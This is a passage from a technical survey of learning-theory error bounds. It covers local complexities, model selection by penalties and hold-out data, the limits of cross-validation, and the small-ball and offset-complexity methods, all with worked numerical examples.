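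Koltchinskii conceded most of this and expected better constants to be "only a matter of time". His main defence was that local complexity explains what makes a problem hard. It becomes $d/n$ for a linear model and $V/(nh)$ for a VC class with margin $h$, and it depends on eigenvalues for kernel methods. Cross-validation may select a good predictor, but it does not show how the error depends on the structure of the class. This argument supports local complexity as an explanation of rates, but does not answer the complaint of a user who wants a number.

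### Computing the supremum in classification

For classifiers, a weighted form of training on altered labels gives the local average. Bartlett and colleagues show that, when labels and signs are both $\pm1$, the empirical Rademacher average over classifiers with training error at most $b$ equals one half minus the expected smallest error of those classifiers on purely random labels. Without the limit on training error, this is the relabelling calculation for the whole class.

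The constraint makes the search harder, so they move it into the objective with a multiplier $\mu\ge0$. The search now minimises the error on the random labels plus $\mu$ times the error on the true labels. This is a single weighted classification problem, in which observation $i$ has the label $\mathrm{sign}(\sigma_i+\mu y_i)$ and the weight $|\sigma_i+\mu y_i|$. With $\mu=0.5$, an observation has weight 1.5 if its random and true labels agree. If they disagree, it keeps the random label but has weight 0.5. As $\mu$ grows, the true labels dominate and the search stays closer to classifiers that fit the data.

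If $J(\mu)$ is the smallest weighted error, then for each draw of the signs

$$\min_{\mu\ge0}\Big\{\big(b-\tfrac12\big)\mu+\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n|\sigma_i+\mu y_i|-J(\mu)\Big\}$$

gives, after averaging over the signs, an upper bound on the local average. The star hull adds a search over a scaling factor between 0 and 1. The user repeats the calculation for several draws of the signs, several radii and a grid of values of $\mu$, which is enough because $J$ changes slowly with $\mu$.

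This computes the complexity of the losses, so it leads to the inexact inequality. For ERM, Bartlett and colleagues derive from it an excess risk bound of order $\sqrt{R(f_F)\,\hat r^2}+\hat r^2$. When labels are noisy, the first term dominates and the rate is slow again. For example, if the best classifier errs on 20% of cases and $\hat r^2=0.026$, the first term is 0.072.

### Eigenvalues of the Gram matrix

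Kernel methods allow a calculation without any search. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs, and predictors are weighted sums of the functions $k(x_i,\cdot)$ or limits of such sums. Each has a norm, which for most kernels is larger for rougher functions, and $F$ consists of the functions with norm at most 1. The Gram matrix has entries $k(x_i,x_j)/n$. Let $\hat\lambda_1\ge\hat\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be its eigenvalues. Then

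$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n\{f\in F:\|f\|_n\le r\}\le\Big(\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\min(r^2,\hat\lambda_i)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Each eigenvalue measures how far the class extends in one direction on the sample. The ball cuts off the directions that extend beyond $r$ and leaves the others unchanged. Koltchinskii quotes a lower bound that matches up to a constant for a version that uses differences of functions.

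Corollary 6.7 of the 2005 paper turns this into a bound. Suppose that $k(x,x)\le1$ and that the loss satisfies the conditions of Theorem 5.4. Then, with probability at least $1-6e^{-x}$, the excess risk of ERM over the best function in $F$ is at most $c(\hat r^2+x/n)$, where $c$ depends only on $L$ and $B$, and

$$\hat r^2\le\min_{0\le h\le n}\Big(\frac hn+\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i>h}\hat\lambda_i}\Big).$$

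Each of the $h$ largest directions adds $1/n$ to the bound, as a parameter does in a linear model. The remaining directions together add $\sqrt{S/n}$, where $S$ is their total size.

In the grouped version of the running example, let $k(x,x')$ be 1 if two inputs are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The Gram matrix then has 50 eigenvalues equal to $200/10{,}000=0.02$, and the rest are zero. Taking $h=50$ gives 0.005, which is the exact excess risk of least squares with noise variance 1. The table adds two other eigenvalue patterns that also sum to 1, for $n=10{,}000$.

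| Eigenvalues | Best $h$ | $h/n$ | Remaining directions | Bound on $\hat r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 equal to 0.02 | 50 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| proportional to $1/i^2$ | 11 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 | 0.0034 |

Choosing $h=0$ would give 0.01, the slow rate, in all three rows. The pattern comes from the matrix, whereas the entropy exponent $p$ had to come from a theorem. The unspecified constant $c$ still multiplies every number in the last column.

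### What the sample does not supply

All these calculations maximise over an explicit class. For a kernel ball, the maximum has a closed form in terms of the eigenvalues, but the user must still supply the radius. If the true group averages in the example are about 1, $f^*$ has a norm of about 7 and lies outside the unit ball, so the bound does not cover the approximation error. Enlarging the ball to radius 7 multiplies the contribution of the remaining directions by 7. The bound for 50 equal eigenvalues does not change, but for eigenvalues proportional to $1/i^2$ it rises from 0.0034 to 0.013, even if $c$ stays the same. Neural networks have no such formula, so the user again has to rely on a search that may miss the maximum.

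The range of the functions must also be given in advance, because it sets the scale of $c_1$ and $c_2$. The concentration inequality behind every theorem here requires bounded functions. Bartlett and Mendelson listed a version for unbounded classes with light tails as an open problem.

The constant $B$ appears in both the definition of $\hat\phi$ and the final bound in Theorem 5.4, and in classification it still depends on the unknown margin. Bounding the losses directly avoids $B$, but then the training error is multiplied by a factor above 1. Koltchinskii's measured diameter avoids both $B$ and that factor, but computing it requires finding the two predictors that are furthest apart among all those in $F$ that fit the sample almost as well as $\hat f$.

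## Choosing between classes with penalties and held-out data, 2001 to 2025

So far the class $F$ has been fixed. In practice a user has several candidate classes and must choose one, for instance by deciding how many features to use. This is called model selection, and it is the most practical use of oracle inequalities. The oracle is the class with the smallest excess risk, and the inequality limits how much worse a data-driven choice can be.

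In the grouped version of the running example, suppose the user can also merge the 50 groups into 10 broad ones or split them into 500 small ones, and that merging creates an approximation error of 0.002. The three classes are nested, since the class with 500 groups contains the class with 50, which contains the class with 10.

| Class | Approximation error | Expected excess risk over $f^*$ | Expected training error | Training error plus $2\sigma^2d/n$ |
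|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 broad groups | 0.002 | 0.003 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| 50 groups | 0 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 500 small groups | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The oracle chooses the 10 broad groups, although $f^*$ is not in that class. Minimising the training error selects the 500 small groups, which have the largest excess risk. Adding $2\sigma^2d/n$ to the training error corrects this, because on average the training error is $\sigma^2d/n$ below the risk of the best function in the class, and the risk of the fitted function is $\sigma^2d/n$ above it. The corrected criterion is Mallows's $C_p$, which requires the dimension of each class and the noise variance.

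### Structural risk minimisation

Structural risk minimisation applies the same idea to general classes $F_1,F_2,\dots$. Let $\hat f_k$ be the ERM in $F_k$ and $f_k$ the best predictor in $F_k$. The user chooses the $\hat k$ that minimises $R_n(\hat f_k)+\mathrm{pen}(k)$, where the penalty grows with the complexity of the class. In their 2002 paper on model selection, Bartlett and colleagues show that any upper estimate of the risk of $\hat f_k$ supplies such a penalty. For classifiers with VC dimensions $V_k$, a version of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality leads to

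$$\mathbb E R(\hat f_{\hat k})-R(f^*)\le\min_k\Big[\underbrace{R(f_k)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{V_k\log(2n)+\log4}{n}}}_{\text{a priori: }V_k}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2\log k}{n}}}_{\text{a priori: order of the list}}\Big]+\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

The penalty is the sum of the two a priori terms. The second accounts for the search over classes by lowering the probability that the risk estimate fails for class $k$ by a factor of $k^2$, so the failure probabilities have a finite sum even for an infinite list of classes. The rest of the proof uses the facts that the penalised training error of the chosen class is at most that of any other class $k$, and that $R_n(\hat f_k)$ is at most $R_n(f_k)$, whose mean is $R(f_k)$.

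The user needs $V_k$ for every class and must order the classes before seeing the data. The procedure balances the approximation errors against complexity without using their values. Those values are unknown, so nobody can compute the right-hand side of the bound.

The penalties are also large. Let $F_k$ contain the linear classifiers on the first $k$ features, with $n=10{,}000$. The penalty is 0.12 for 10 features and 0.25 for 50, so the rule selects 50 features over 10 only if they lower the training error by about 0.13. Bartlett and colleagues also replace $V_k$ with the number $S_k$ of label patterns that the class produces on the sample, but the proof then multiplies $\log S_k$ by 12. For 50 features, the new complexity term is smaller than the old one only if $\log S_k$ is below about 41, and $\log S_k$ can be as large as 315.

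### Local penalties for nested classes

Penalties of order $1/\sqrt n$ cannot detect the small differences between classes that matter when the variance condition holds. Local complexities can, and for nested classes they give an exact oracle inequality. Koltchinskii proves this in the rejoinder of 2006, crediting the observation to Bartlett. Let $\delta_k$ be a bound for class $k$ that does not decrease with $k$. Suppose that for every $k$ and every $f$ in $F_k$, the true excess risk over the best in $F_k$ is at most twice the empirical excess risk plus $\delta_k$, and the same holds with the two exchanged. If $\hat k$ minimises $R_n(\hat f_k)+4\delta_k$, then

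$$R(\hat f_{\hat k})\le\min_j\big[R(f_j)+9\delta_j\big].$$

The proof compares the chosen class with an arbitrary class $j$, always inside the larger of the two.

If $F_j$ is the larger class, it contains $\hat f_{\hat k}$. By the choice of $\hat k$, the training error of $\hat f_{\hat k}$ exceeds that of $\hat f_j$ by at most $4\delta_j$. The excess risk of $\hat f_{\hat k}$ within $F_j$ is at most twice this plus $\delta_j$, which is $9\delta_j$.

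If $F_{\hat k}$ is the larger class and $\delta_{\hat k}\le9\delta_j$, the excess risk of $\hat f_{\hat k}$ within its own class is at most $\delta_{\hat k}$, and so at most $9\delta_j$. If $\delta_{\hat k}>9\delta_j$, $F_{\hat k}$ was chosen despite its much higher penalty, so every member of $F_j$ has a training error at least $3\delta_{\hat k}$ above the minimum in $F_{\hat k}$. The true excess risk of each member is then at least $\delta_{\hat k}$, so none has a lower risk than $\hat f_{\hat k}$.

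Both fluctuations thus concern a difference between two predictors in one class, and the approximation error appears in the bound with a factor of 1. Bartlett and Mendelson state the same result with a penalty of $3.5\,\delta_k$. The bound $\delta_k$ can be computed from the data using the empirical local complexities of the previous section, so the procedure adapts to the margin without needing it as an input.

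For least squares with fixed inputs, the inequality $(a+b)^2\le2a^2+2b^2$ implies that the two conditions hold exactly with $\delta_k=2\|\Pi_kw\|^2/n$, where $\Pi_k$ projects onto the $k$th class. The mean of $\delta_k$ is $2\sigma^2d/n$, and the penalty $4\delta_k$ is about four times the ideal one. In the table's example, this penalty selects the 10 broad groups. The guarantee is $0.002+9\times0.002=0.02$, and the actual excess risk is 0.003. But the rule would keep selecting the broad groups until their approximation error reached about 0.028, while the oracle would switch at 0.004.

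Bounds for nested classes can also decrease as the classes grow. For example, the class that contains only the constants 0 and 1 is harder to learn from than the class of all constants between them. Koltchinskii warns against automatically forcing penalties to increase with class size, because the larger class would then get a penalty that reflects the difficulty of the smaller one.

### Reading the noise level from the selected dimension

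Blanchard and Massart objected to constants such as 4 and 9 and proposed setting the penalty from the data. Suppose the classes have increasing dimension $d$ and all contain $f^*$, and the penalty is $\alpha d$. Each extra dimension lowers the training error by about $\sigma^2/n$, so the rule selects the largest class if $\alpha$ is below $\sigma^2/n$, and the selected dimension drops sharply above this value. The user can find the drop by varying $\alpha$, and doubling the value of $\alpha$ where it occurs gives the ideal penalty $2\sigma^2d/n$. In the running example the drop occurs near $\alpha=0.0001$.

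This replaces the noise variance with an observation, but the user still needs the dimensions and a list that is not too rich. Birgé and Massart proved results of this type for Gaussian regression, but Blanchard and Massart left the justification for classification open. For penalised least squares, *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection within a basic Rademacher framework* (2025) extends the Gaussian oracle inequality to noise built from random signs. The penalty still contains the noise variance, the dimension and a constant $K>1$.

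### When the classes are not nested

A small class may satisfy a much better margin condition than a large one. Arlot and Bartlett (2008), in *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning*, asked whether a selection rule can benefit from this without knowing the margins. Let $h_k$ be the margin parameter of class $k$, so that for every $f$ in $F_k$ the variance of the excess loss over $f^*$ is at most $1/h_k$ times the excess risk over $f^*$. For $M$ nested classes with VC dimensions $V_k$, a penalty of 3.5 times the empirical local complexity gives, with high probability,

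$$R(\hat f_{\hat k})-R(f^*)\le C\min_k\Big[R(f_k)-R(f^*)+\frac{\log M+\log n+V_k\log(enh_k/V_k)}{nh_k}\Big].$$

Each class has its own $h_k$, and $f^*$ need not belong to any of them. The penalties need not increase along the list. However, the constant $C$ exceeds 1.

Without nesting, no selection rule can guarantee this for every distribution. Arlot and Bartlett prove it with two classes of one classifier each. For every sample size and every selection rule, including randomised ones, there is a distribution for which the excess risk exceeds such a bound by a factor of order $\sqrt n/\log n$, with a probability that does not shrink as the sample grows.

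For example, suppose that 99.99% of inputs are of type $a$ and the rest are of type $b$, where the label is always 1. Classifier $f_0$ predicts 0 everywhere, and $f_1$ predicts 1 at $a$ and 0 at $b$. The probability of label 1 at $a$ is either 0.495 or 0.505. In the first case $f_0$ is wrong only at $b$, so its excess risk is 0.0001 and its margin parameter is about 1. A bound of the kind above, with constants left out, would be about 0.0015. But with $n=10{,}000$, any rule for choosing between $f_0$ and $f_1$ picks the wrong one with probability at least 0.16 in one of the two cases, and the wrong classifier has an excess risk of 0.0101, about seven times the bound. With a million observations, probabilities of 0.4995 and 0.5005, and one input in a million of type $b$, the excess risk of the wrong classifier is about 50 times the bound.

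Nesting removes the conflict because it makes the smaller class the default, whereas neither of two separate classes has priority. If the list is $\{f_0\}\subset\{f_0,f_1\}$, the larger class contains two almost equally good classifiers that disagree almost everywhere. Its margin parameter is about 0.01, so the inequality guarantees only a slow rate for that class. A rule that stays with $f_0$ unless $f_1$ is clearly better satisfies the inequality for both classes.

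Arlot and Bartlett also consider adding to each penalty the typical fluctuation of the training error of $f_k$ relative to that of $f^*$. This would restore the guarantee, but the fluctuation depends on $f^*$, and their theorem implies that no estimate of it is accurate enough for all distributions. The problem disappears if all classes share the same margin condition, or if the oracle's excess risk is at least of order $1/\sqrt n$.

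### The hold-out inequality

Hold-out selection trains $M$ candidates $\hat f_1,\dots,\hat f_M$ on one part of the data and picks the one with the smallest average loss $R'$ on $m$ other observations, without using a penalty. Once the training part is fixed, the candidates are $M$ fixed functions, so the argument for finite classes applies whatever classes or algorithms produced them.

Let $e_j=R(\hat f_j)-R(f^*)$, let $\hat\jmath$ be the selected candidate and $j^*$ the best one. Suppose that losses lie in $[0,1]$ and that the mean square of each candidate's excess loss over $f^*$ is at most $Be_j$. Since $R'(\hat f_{\hat\jmath})\le R'(\hat f_{j^*})$,

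$$e_{\hat\jmath}-e_{j^*}\le\big[R(\hat f_{\hat\jmath})-R(\hat f_{j^*})\big]-\big[R'(\hat f_{\hat\jmath})-R'(\hat f_{j^*})\big].$$

The loss difference between candidates $j$ and $j^*$ has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{Be_j}+\sqrt{Be_{j^*}}$. By Bernstein's inequality, applied to all candidates with $y=\log M+x$, the right-hand side is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2y}{m}}\Big(\sqrt{Be_{\hat\jmath}}+\sqrt{Be_{j^*}}\Big)+\frac{y}{3m}$$

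with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, each square-root term is at most $\epsilon e+By/(2\epsilon m)$, with $e$ the corresponding excess risk. Collecting terms gives

$$e_{\hat\jmath}\le\frac{1+\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\,\min_je_j+\frac{\log M+x}{(1-\epsilon)\,m}\Big(\frac B\epsilon+\frac13\Big).$$

Blanchard and Massart published this argument in a more general form. The bound contains no VC dimension, covering number or Rademacher average, and it does not require the classes to be nested. With $M=20$, $m=2{,}000$, $B=1$, $x=3$ and $\epsilon=\frac12$, the selection term is 0.014. With 2,000 candidates it is 0.025. The constant $B$ must hold for all candidates together. For the pair $f_0$ and $f_1$ above it is about 100, so the inequality does not contradict the impossibility theorem.

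The factor in front of $\min_je_j$ is 3 for $\epsilon=\frac12$. It multiplies only the excess risk, not the noise, but it cannot be removed in general, because exact inequalities for picking one member of a finite class have only the slow rate $\sqrt{(\log M)/m}$. For example, if the candidates are the constants 0 and 1 under squared loss and $Y$ has mean 0.495, their excess risks over $f^*$ are 0.245 and 0.255, so a bound with the factor 3 allows either choice. Tsybakov (2006), in a further *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, notes that averaging the candidates with data-dependent weights reaches the rate $(\log M)/m$ without the factor, whereas selecting a single candidate does not in general. In this example, equal weights give the prediction 0.5, with an excess risk of 0.000025.

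The factor matters less when the candidates are poor. Mitchell and van de Geer (2008), in *Optimal oracle inequalities for model selection*, prove that, up to a smaller term,

$$\mathbb E\,e_{\hat\jmath}\le\Big(\sqrt{\min_je_j}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2M)}{m}}\Big)^2,$$

where $C^2=4\sigma^2$ for least squares with fixed inputs, the same constant as $B$ in the running example. If the best of 20 candidates has an excess risk of 0.5, the bound is about 0.7 with $\sigma=1$ and $m=2{,}000$, compared with more than 1.5 from the factor 3.

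### The inputs of the hold-out inequality

Hold-out leaves less data for training. If the user keeps 2,000 of the 10,000 observations for selection, least squares on the remaining 8,000 has an excess risk of $50/8{,}000=0.00625$ instead of 0.005. Retraining the selected method on all the data usually removes this increase, but the inequality does not cover the retrained predictor.

The held-out observations must also be independent draws from the distribution on which the predictor will be used. Blanchard and Massart point out that hold-out may fail when observations are independent but not identically distributed, as in regression with fixed inputs. An image, for instance, has no second set of pixels at the same positions, and removing some pixels changes the problem. Penalties still work in this setting, and wild refitting also keeps the inputs fixed.

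The numerical bound requires the value of $B$, but the selection rule does not use it.

The loss is assumed to be bounded partly for convenience. Mitchell and van de Geer replace this assumption with a moment condition that Gaussian noise satisfies. The extra risk from selection is larger for heavier tails. If the probability that the largest excess loss exceeds $K$ falls like $K^{-s}$, the extra risk is of order $((\log M)/m)^{(s-1)/s}$, which is the slow rate again when $s=2$. They also show that this rate is essentially unavoidable once there are more than about $\sqrt m$ candidates.

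### Comparing predictors and certifying one

In the running example, the loss of a good predictor on one observation is almost $w_i^2$, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt2$. The average over 2,000 held-out observations has a standard error of $1.41/\sqrt{2{,}000}=0.032$, several times the excess risk. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take two million observations. The average also estimates the whole risk, about 1.006, so the user would have to subtract the unknown noise variance to get the excess risk.

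Comparing two predictors on the same observations is much more precise than estimating the risk of each directly. If the predictors are 0.05 apart in root mean square, their losses differ by about $2w_i\times0.05$, which has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average difference has a standard error of 0.002. A predictor at distance $r$ from $f^*$ has an excess risk of $r^2$, and its comparison with $f^*$ has a standard error of $2r/\sqrt m$. The excess risk is more than two standard errors once $r^2$ is above $16/m$, or 0.008 here. Comparisons can therefore detect differences in risk of order $1/m$, while direct estimates of the risk are accurate only to order $1/\sqrt m$.

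An excess risk is itself a comparison, between $\hat f$ and the unknown best predictor $f_F$. Van de Geer (2006), in another *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, uses a second training run to get round this. Let $\hat f$ be the ERM on one half of the data and $\hat f'$ the ERM on the other half, and let $R'$ be the average loss on the second half. Since $\hat f'$ minimises $R'$, it fits the second half at least as well as $f_F$ does. With the variance condition and Bernstein's inequality, this gives

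$$(1-\epsilon)\,\big[R(\hat f)-R(f_F)\big]\le R'(\hat f)-R'(\hat f')+\frac{Bx}{2\epsilon m}+\frac xm$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$, where $m$ is the size of each half. In the running example with two halves of 5,000, the difference on the right is $\|\hat f-\hat f'\|_n^2$, with mean 0.02. Taking $B=4$, $x=3$ and $\epsilon=0.2$, and ignoring that Gaussian losses are unbounded, the bound on the excess risk is about 0.033, compared with a true value of 0.01. The VC inequality gave 1.06 for classifiers on the same features.

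This bound doesn't require the complexity of $F$ to be known in advance, because the second training run measures how much the class can overfit. But it does require $B$ for the class, and training must reach the true minimum. Van de Geer builds a penalty from two such differences and concedes that it can't be used in many problems, including classification, because the margin is unknown.

### What cross-validation estimates

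Cross-validation uses every observation for testing. The user divides the data into, say, ten folds, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeats this until every fold has been used for testing, and averages the errors. In the running example this reduces the standard error to about 0.014, which is still almost three times the excess risk.

Cross-validation also estimates the average risk over training sets, not the risk of the predictor at hand. For least squares with Gaussian noise of constant variance, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that, given the inputs, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the risk of that predictor. Adding a linear function of the features to all responses shifts every fit by that function and leaves all test errors unchanged. The estimate therefore depends only on the residuals of the full fit, while the excess risk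 depends only on the fitted noise $\Pi w$, and for Gaussian noise the residuals and the fitted noise are independent. In the running example, the user cannot tell from the cross-validation score whether this particular $\hat f$ has an excess risk of 0.003 or 0.007. The same independence holds for the estimates from a single data split and Mallows's $C_p$.

The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation are too narrow. Each observation is used for both training and testing, so the errors in different folds are correlated, and a standard error that ignores this is too small. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, of which four mattered, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to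 reach the intended rate. Their remedy, nested cross-validation, repeats the procedure within the training folds to estimate the variance. Its intervals had close to the intended coverage in many examples.

Bates and colleagues cite earlier results that cross-validation compares two models more easily than it estimates the error of one. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) shows a limit to this advantage. Its experiment used the Lasso, which is linear regression with the same kind of penalty on the coefficients. Cross-validation intervals had accurate coverage for the error of a single Lasso fit, but they contained the difference in error between two fits with slightly different penalties far less often than they should have. This failure can persist at any sample size. Coverage depends on how stable the fits are relative to the quantity being estimated.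 The difference between two similar fits varies so little that small changes from retraining on each fold become important. A single held-out comparison of two finished predictors avoids this problem because it involves no retraining.

### The risk of the best predictor in the class

We can estimate the risk of $\hat f$ from held-out data under almost no assumptions, so we need only add a lower bound on $R(f_F)$ to get an upper bound on the excess risk over $f_F$. In *Are all models wrong?*, Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) studied when such a lower bound can be valid for every distribution.

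If $F$ cannot fit the training data perfectly, one always exists. The smallest training error in the class is on average at most $R(f_F)$, so by Markov's inequality $\alpha R_n(\hat f)$ exceeds $R(f_F)$ with probability at most $\alpha$. For losses in $[0,1]$ there is a much better version,

$$R(f_F)\ge R_n(\hat f)-\sqrt{\frac{2R_n(\hat f)\log(1/\alpha)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Suppose a classifier has a training error of 0.20 on 8,000 observations and an error of 0.22 on 2,000 held-out ones. With $\alpha=0.05$, the best risk in the class is at least 0.188. By Hoeffding's inequality the risk of the classifier is at most 0.247, so with 90% confidence its excess risk is at most 0.06. The calculation uses no complexity measure and no variance condition, but the classifier must be the true minimiser of the training error.

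If the class can fit the training data perfectly, the training error is zero and so is this lower bound, which makes the bound on the excess risk the same as the bound on the risk. Van de Geer's bound fails in the same way, because $R'(\hat f')$ is also zero.

Müller and colleagues prove that for very rich classes no cleverer formula helps. If $F$ can fit any $N$ observations from the distribution perfectly, then every lower bound that is valid for all distributions is positive with probability at most

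$$\alpha+\frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

In the proof, the user's sample of $n$ observations is drawn from a larger pool of $N$. If the draws are with replacement, the pool is itself the distribution being sampled, and some member of $F$ has zero risk under it, so a valid lower bound must be zero with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Drawing without replacement gives an ordinary sample from the original distribution. The two schemes differ only if some observation is drawn twice, which has probability at most $n^2/(2N)$, so on an ordinary sample the lower bound is positive with probability at most $\alpha + n^2/(2N)$. For $n=10{,}000$ and a class that can fit a billion observations, this limit is 0.10 at $\alpha=0.05$. A rule that ignores the data and returns infinity 5% of the time and zero otherwise already achieves 0.05.

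For classes that can fit between $n$ and about $n^2$ observations, whether the data can give a positive lower bound on the risk depends on the class. Functions that take at most $K$ different values can fit $K$ observations, yet with $n=10{,}000$ a positive lower bound exists for $K$ up to about 13 million. By the birthday argument, two of the 10,000 inputs probably share a predicted value, while their responses differ. This bound proves only that the risk is not exactly zero, because the smallest gap between two of 10,000 responses is tiny. For linear functions of $d$ Gaussian features, the lower bound becomes useless much earlier, once $d$ is well above $n$. With about a million features and 10,000 observations, the limit on the probability is again 0.10.

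Under squared loss, knowing the noise variance $\sigma^2$ in advance removes the obstacle. It is the risk of $f^*$, so it is a lower bound on $R(f_F)$ for every class. If the user knows that $\sigma=1$ and measures a held-out risk of 1.005 with a standard error of 0.032, the excess risk is at most about 0.06 with 95% confidence.

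## Bounds with weaker conditions on the loss and the class, 2014 to 2026

The hold-out bounds and most bounds from local complexities needed the constant $B$ of the variance condition. Most of these bounds also assumed a bounded loss. Since 2014 several researchers have weakened these conditions, and some have found simpler ways to get the same rates.

### The small-ball method

Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, studied ERM with squared loss over a convex class without assuming boundedness. The assumption rules out even Gaussian noise. Earlier proofs also used it to replace every noise value with the largest possible one, so their bounds did not improve when the noise became small.

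Let $\xi_i=y_i-f_F(x_i)$ be the part of a response that the best predictor in $F$ misses, and let $h=f-f_F$. Expanding the squares gives

$$R_n(f)-R_n(f_F)=\|h\|_n^2-\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_ih(x_i).$$

ERM can choose $f$ only if this is zero or negative. To rule $f$ out, one needs a lower bound on $\|h\|_n^2$ and an upper bound on the noise term. An unusually large value of $h$ only increases $\|h\|_n^2$, so it cannot invalidate the lower bound. Mendelson's example is a variable that equals $\pm2\sqrt n$ with probability $1/n^2$ and $\pm1$ otherwise. Its average square is never below 1. For $n=10{,}000$, the expected value of that average is 1.0004, but in about one sample in 10,000 a value of $\pm200$ appears and raises the average to about 5.

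The lower bound requires only the small-ball condition. Write $\|h\|^2=\mathbb E\,h(X)^2$. There must be constants $u,q>0$ such that, for all $f$ and $g$ in $F$,

$$\mathbb P\big(|f(X)-g(X)|\ge u\,\|f-g\|\big)\ge q.$$

The condition requires any two predictors $f$ and $g$ to differ by at least a fixed fraction $u$ of their distance $\|f-g\|$ on at least a fixed share $q$ of inputs. About $qn$ or more of the $n$ sample inputs then show such a difference, which keeps $\|f-g\|_n^2$ above a fixed fraction of $\|f-g\|^2$. The condition holds with $u=\frac12$ and $q=(3/(4L^2))^2$ if the fourth moments satisfy $(\mathbb E h^4)^{1/4}\le L\|h\|$ for all differences $h=f-g$.

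Mendelson's theorem bounds $\|\hat f-f_F\|$ by twice the larger of two radii. The first, $r_{\text{inputs}}$, is the smallest $r$ for which the Rademacher average of the differences $h$ with $\|h\|\le r$ is at most $(uq/32)\,r$. The second, $r_{\text{noise}}$, is a critical radius computed with the products $\sigma_i\xi_i$ in place of the random signs, and it shrinks as the noise does.

If there is no noise, only $r_{\text{inputs}}$ remains. It bounds how far a member of $F$ can be from $f_F$ while agreeing with it at all $n$ inputs. No method can tell such predictors apart. Mendelson quotes a theorem that for any method there is a target for which, with probability at least one half, the error is at least a quarter of the width of the set of these predictors.

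The gain can be large even for bounded data. Suppose the class consists of linear functions of 1,000 independent bounded features, with coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most 1, and that $n=10{,}000$ and the noise has standard deviation 0.01. With unspecified constants set to 1, the older theory bounds the squared error by 0.017, and the new theorem bounds it by 0.00001.

The small-ball condition is still a property of the distribution, and rare features make $q$ small. In the grouped version of the running example, two predictors may differ only in a group that contains 2% of the inputs, so $q$ is at most 0.02. The theorem's probability of failure includes the term $e^{-nq^2/2}$, which is then at least 0.135 at $n=10{,}000$. For 50 Gaussian features $q$ is much larger, but the constant $uq/32$ is so small that $r_{\text{inputs}}$ is infinite until $n$ reaches about 440,000. Mendelson's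 *Extending the small-ball method* (2017) no longer requires all differences to satisfy the same small-ball condition, but its application to ERM assumes the variance condition.

### Subtracting a square inside the supremum

Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, found a way to localise without computing a radius first. Fixed design with $f^*$ in a convex class $F$ shows the idea most simply. The fitted values are the point of the class nearest to the responses, so for every $f$ in $F$

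$$R_n(f)-R_n(\hat f)\ge\|\hat f-f\|_n^2.$$

For a linear class this is Pythagoras's theorem, with equality. Putting $f=f^*$ into the inequality and using the optimism identity gives

$$\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2\le2\,\mathrm{Opt}(\hat f)-\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2\le\sup_{f\in F}\Big\{\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^nw_ih(x_i)-\|h\|_n^2\Big\},\qquad h=f-f^*.$$

The supremum is an offset complexity, here with the actual noise. The offset is the square that it subtracts. Nothing restricts the size of $h$, but distant functions cannot attain the supremum, because the noise term grows in proportion to the distance and the square grows faster. In the running example, the best linear function at distance $r$ from $f^*$ scores about $0.141\,r-r^2$. This is 0.005 at $r=0.071$, zero at $r=0.141$ and $-0.86$ at $r=1$. The exact supremum is $\|\Pi w\|^2/n$, with expectation

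$$\frac{\sigma^2d}n=0.005.$$

The supremum equals the excess risk for every draw of the noise, not only on average. The bound from the unit ball was 0.14.

For a finite class and random signs the proof takes two lines. For any number $a$ and $\lambda=2c$,

$$\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(\sigma_ia-ca^2)}\le e^{\lambda^2a^2/2-\lambda ca^2}=1.$$

The exponential of $\lambda\sum_i(\sigma_ih(x_i)-ch(x_i)^2)$ therefore has mean at most 1 for each function, and the largest of $M$ such exponentials has mean at most $M$. Taking logarithms gives a bound of $\log M/(2cn)$ on the expected offset complexity. With $M=1{,}000$, $n=10{,}000$ and $c=\frac12$, the bound is 0.0007, while the ordinary Rademacher average of 1,000 functions with values $\pm1$ can be about 0.037.

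For classes with entropy exponent $p$, offset complexity gives the same rates as the critical radius. Liang and colleagues also prove a lower bound, in terms of offset complexity, on the worst-case excess risk of any method.

The linear formula also holds when the noise is uneven or the best linear function differs from $f^*$. When the products $\sigma_i\xi_i$ replace the noise, the offset complexity is the average of $\xi_i^2$ weighted by how much each response influences its own fitted value. In the balanced design, this equals $d/n$ times the average of $\xi_i^2$. An approximation error of 0.1 raises the offset complexity from 0.005 to 0.0055.

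In random design $\|h\|_n$ and $\|h\|$ differ, which adds constants. If predictions are at most $K$ in size and errors $|y-f(x)|$ are at most $M$, then for ERM over a convex class the expected excess risk over $f_F$ is at most

$$\Big(2M+\frac{3K}2\Big)\,\mathbb E\sup_h\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(2\sigma_ih(x_i)-c'h(x_i)^2\big),\qquad c'=\min\Big(\frac1{4M},\frac1{12K}\Big).$$

In the bounded version of the running example, responses and predictions lie in $[-1,1]$, so $K=1$ and $M=2$. The supremum has mean at most $12\times0.005=0.06$. The new bound is 0.33, but it holds only in expectation. The 2005 theorem gave 56 for the same problem.

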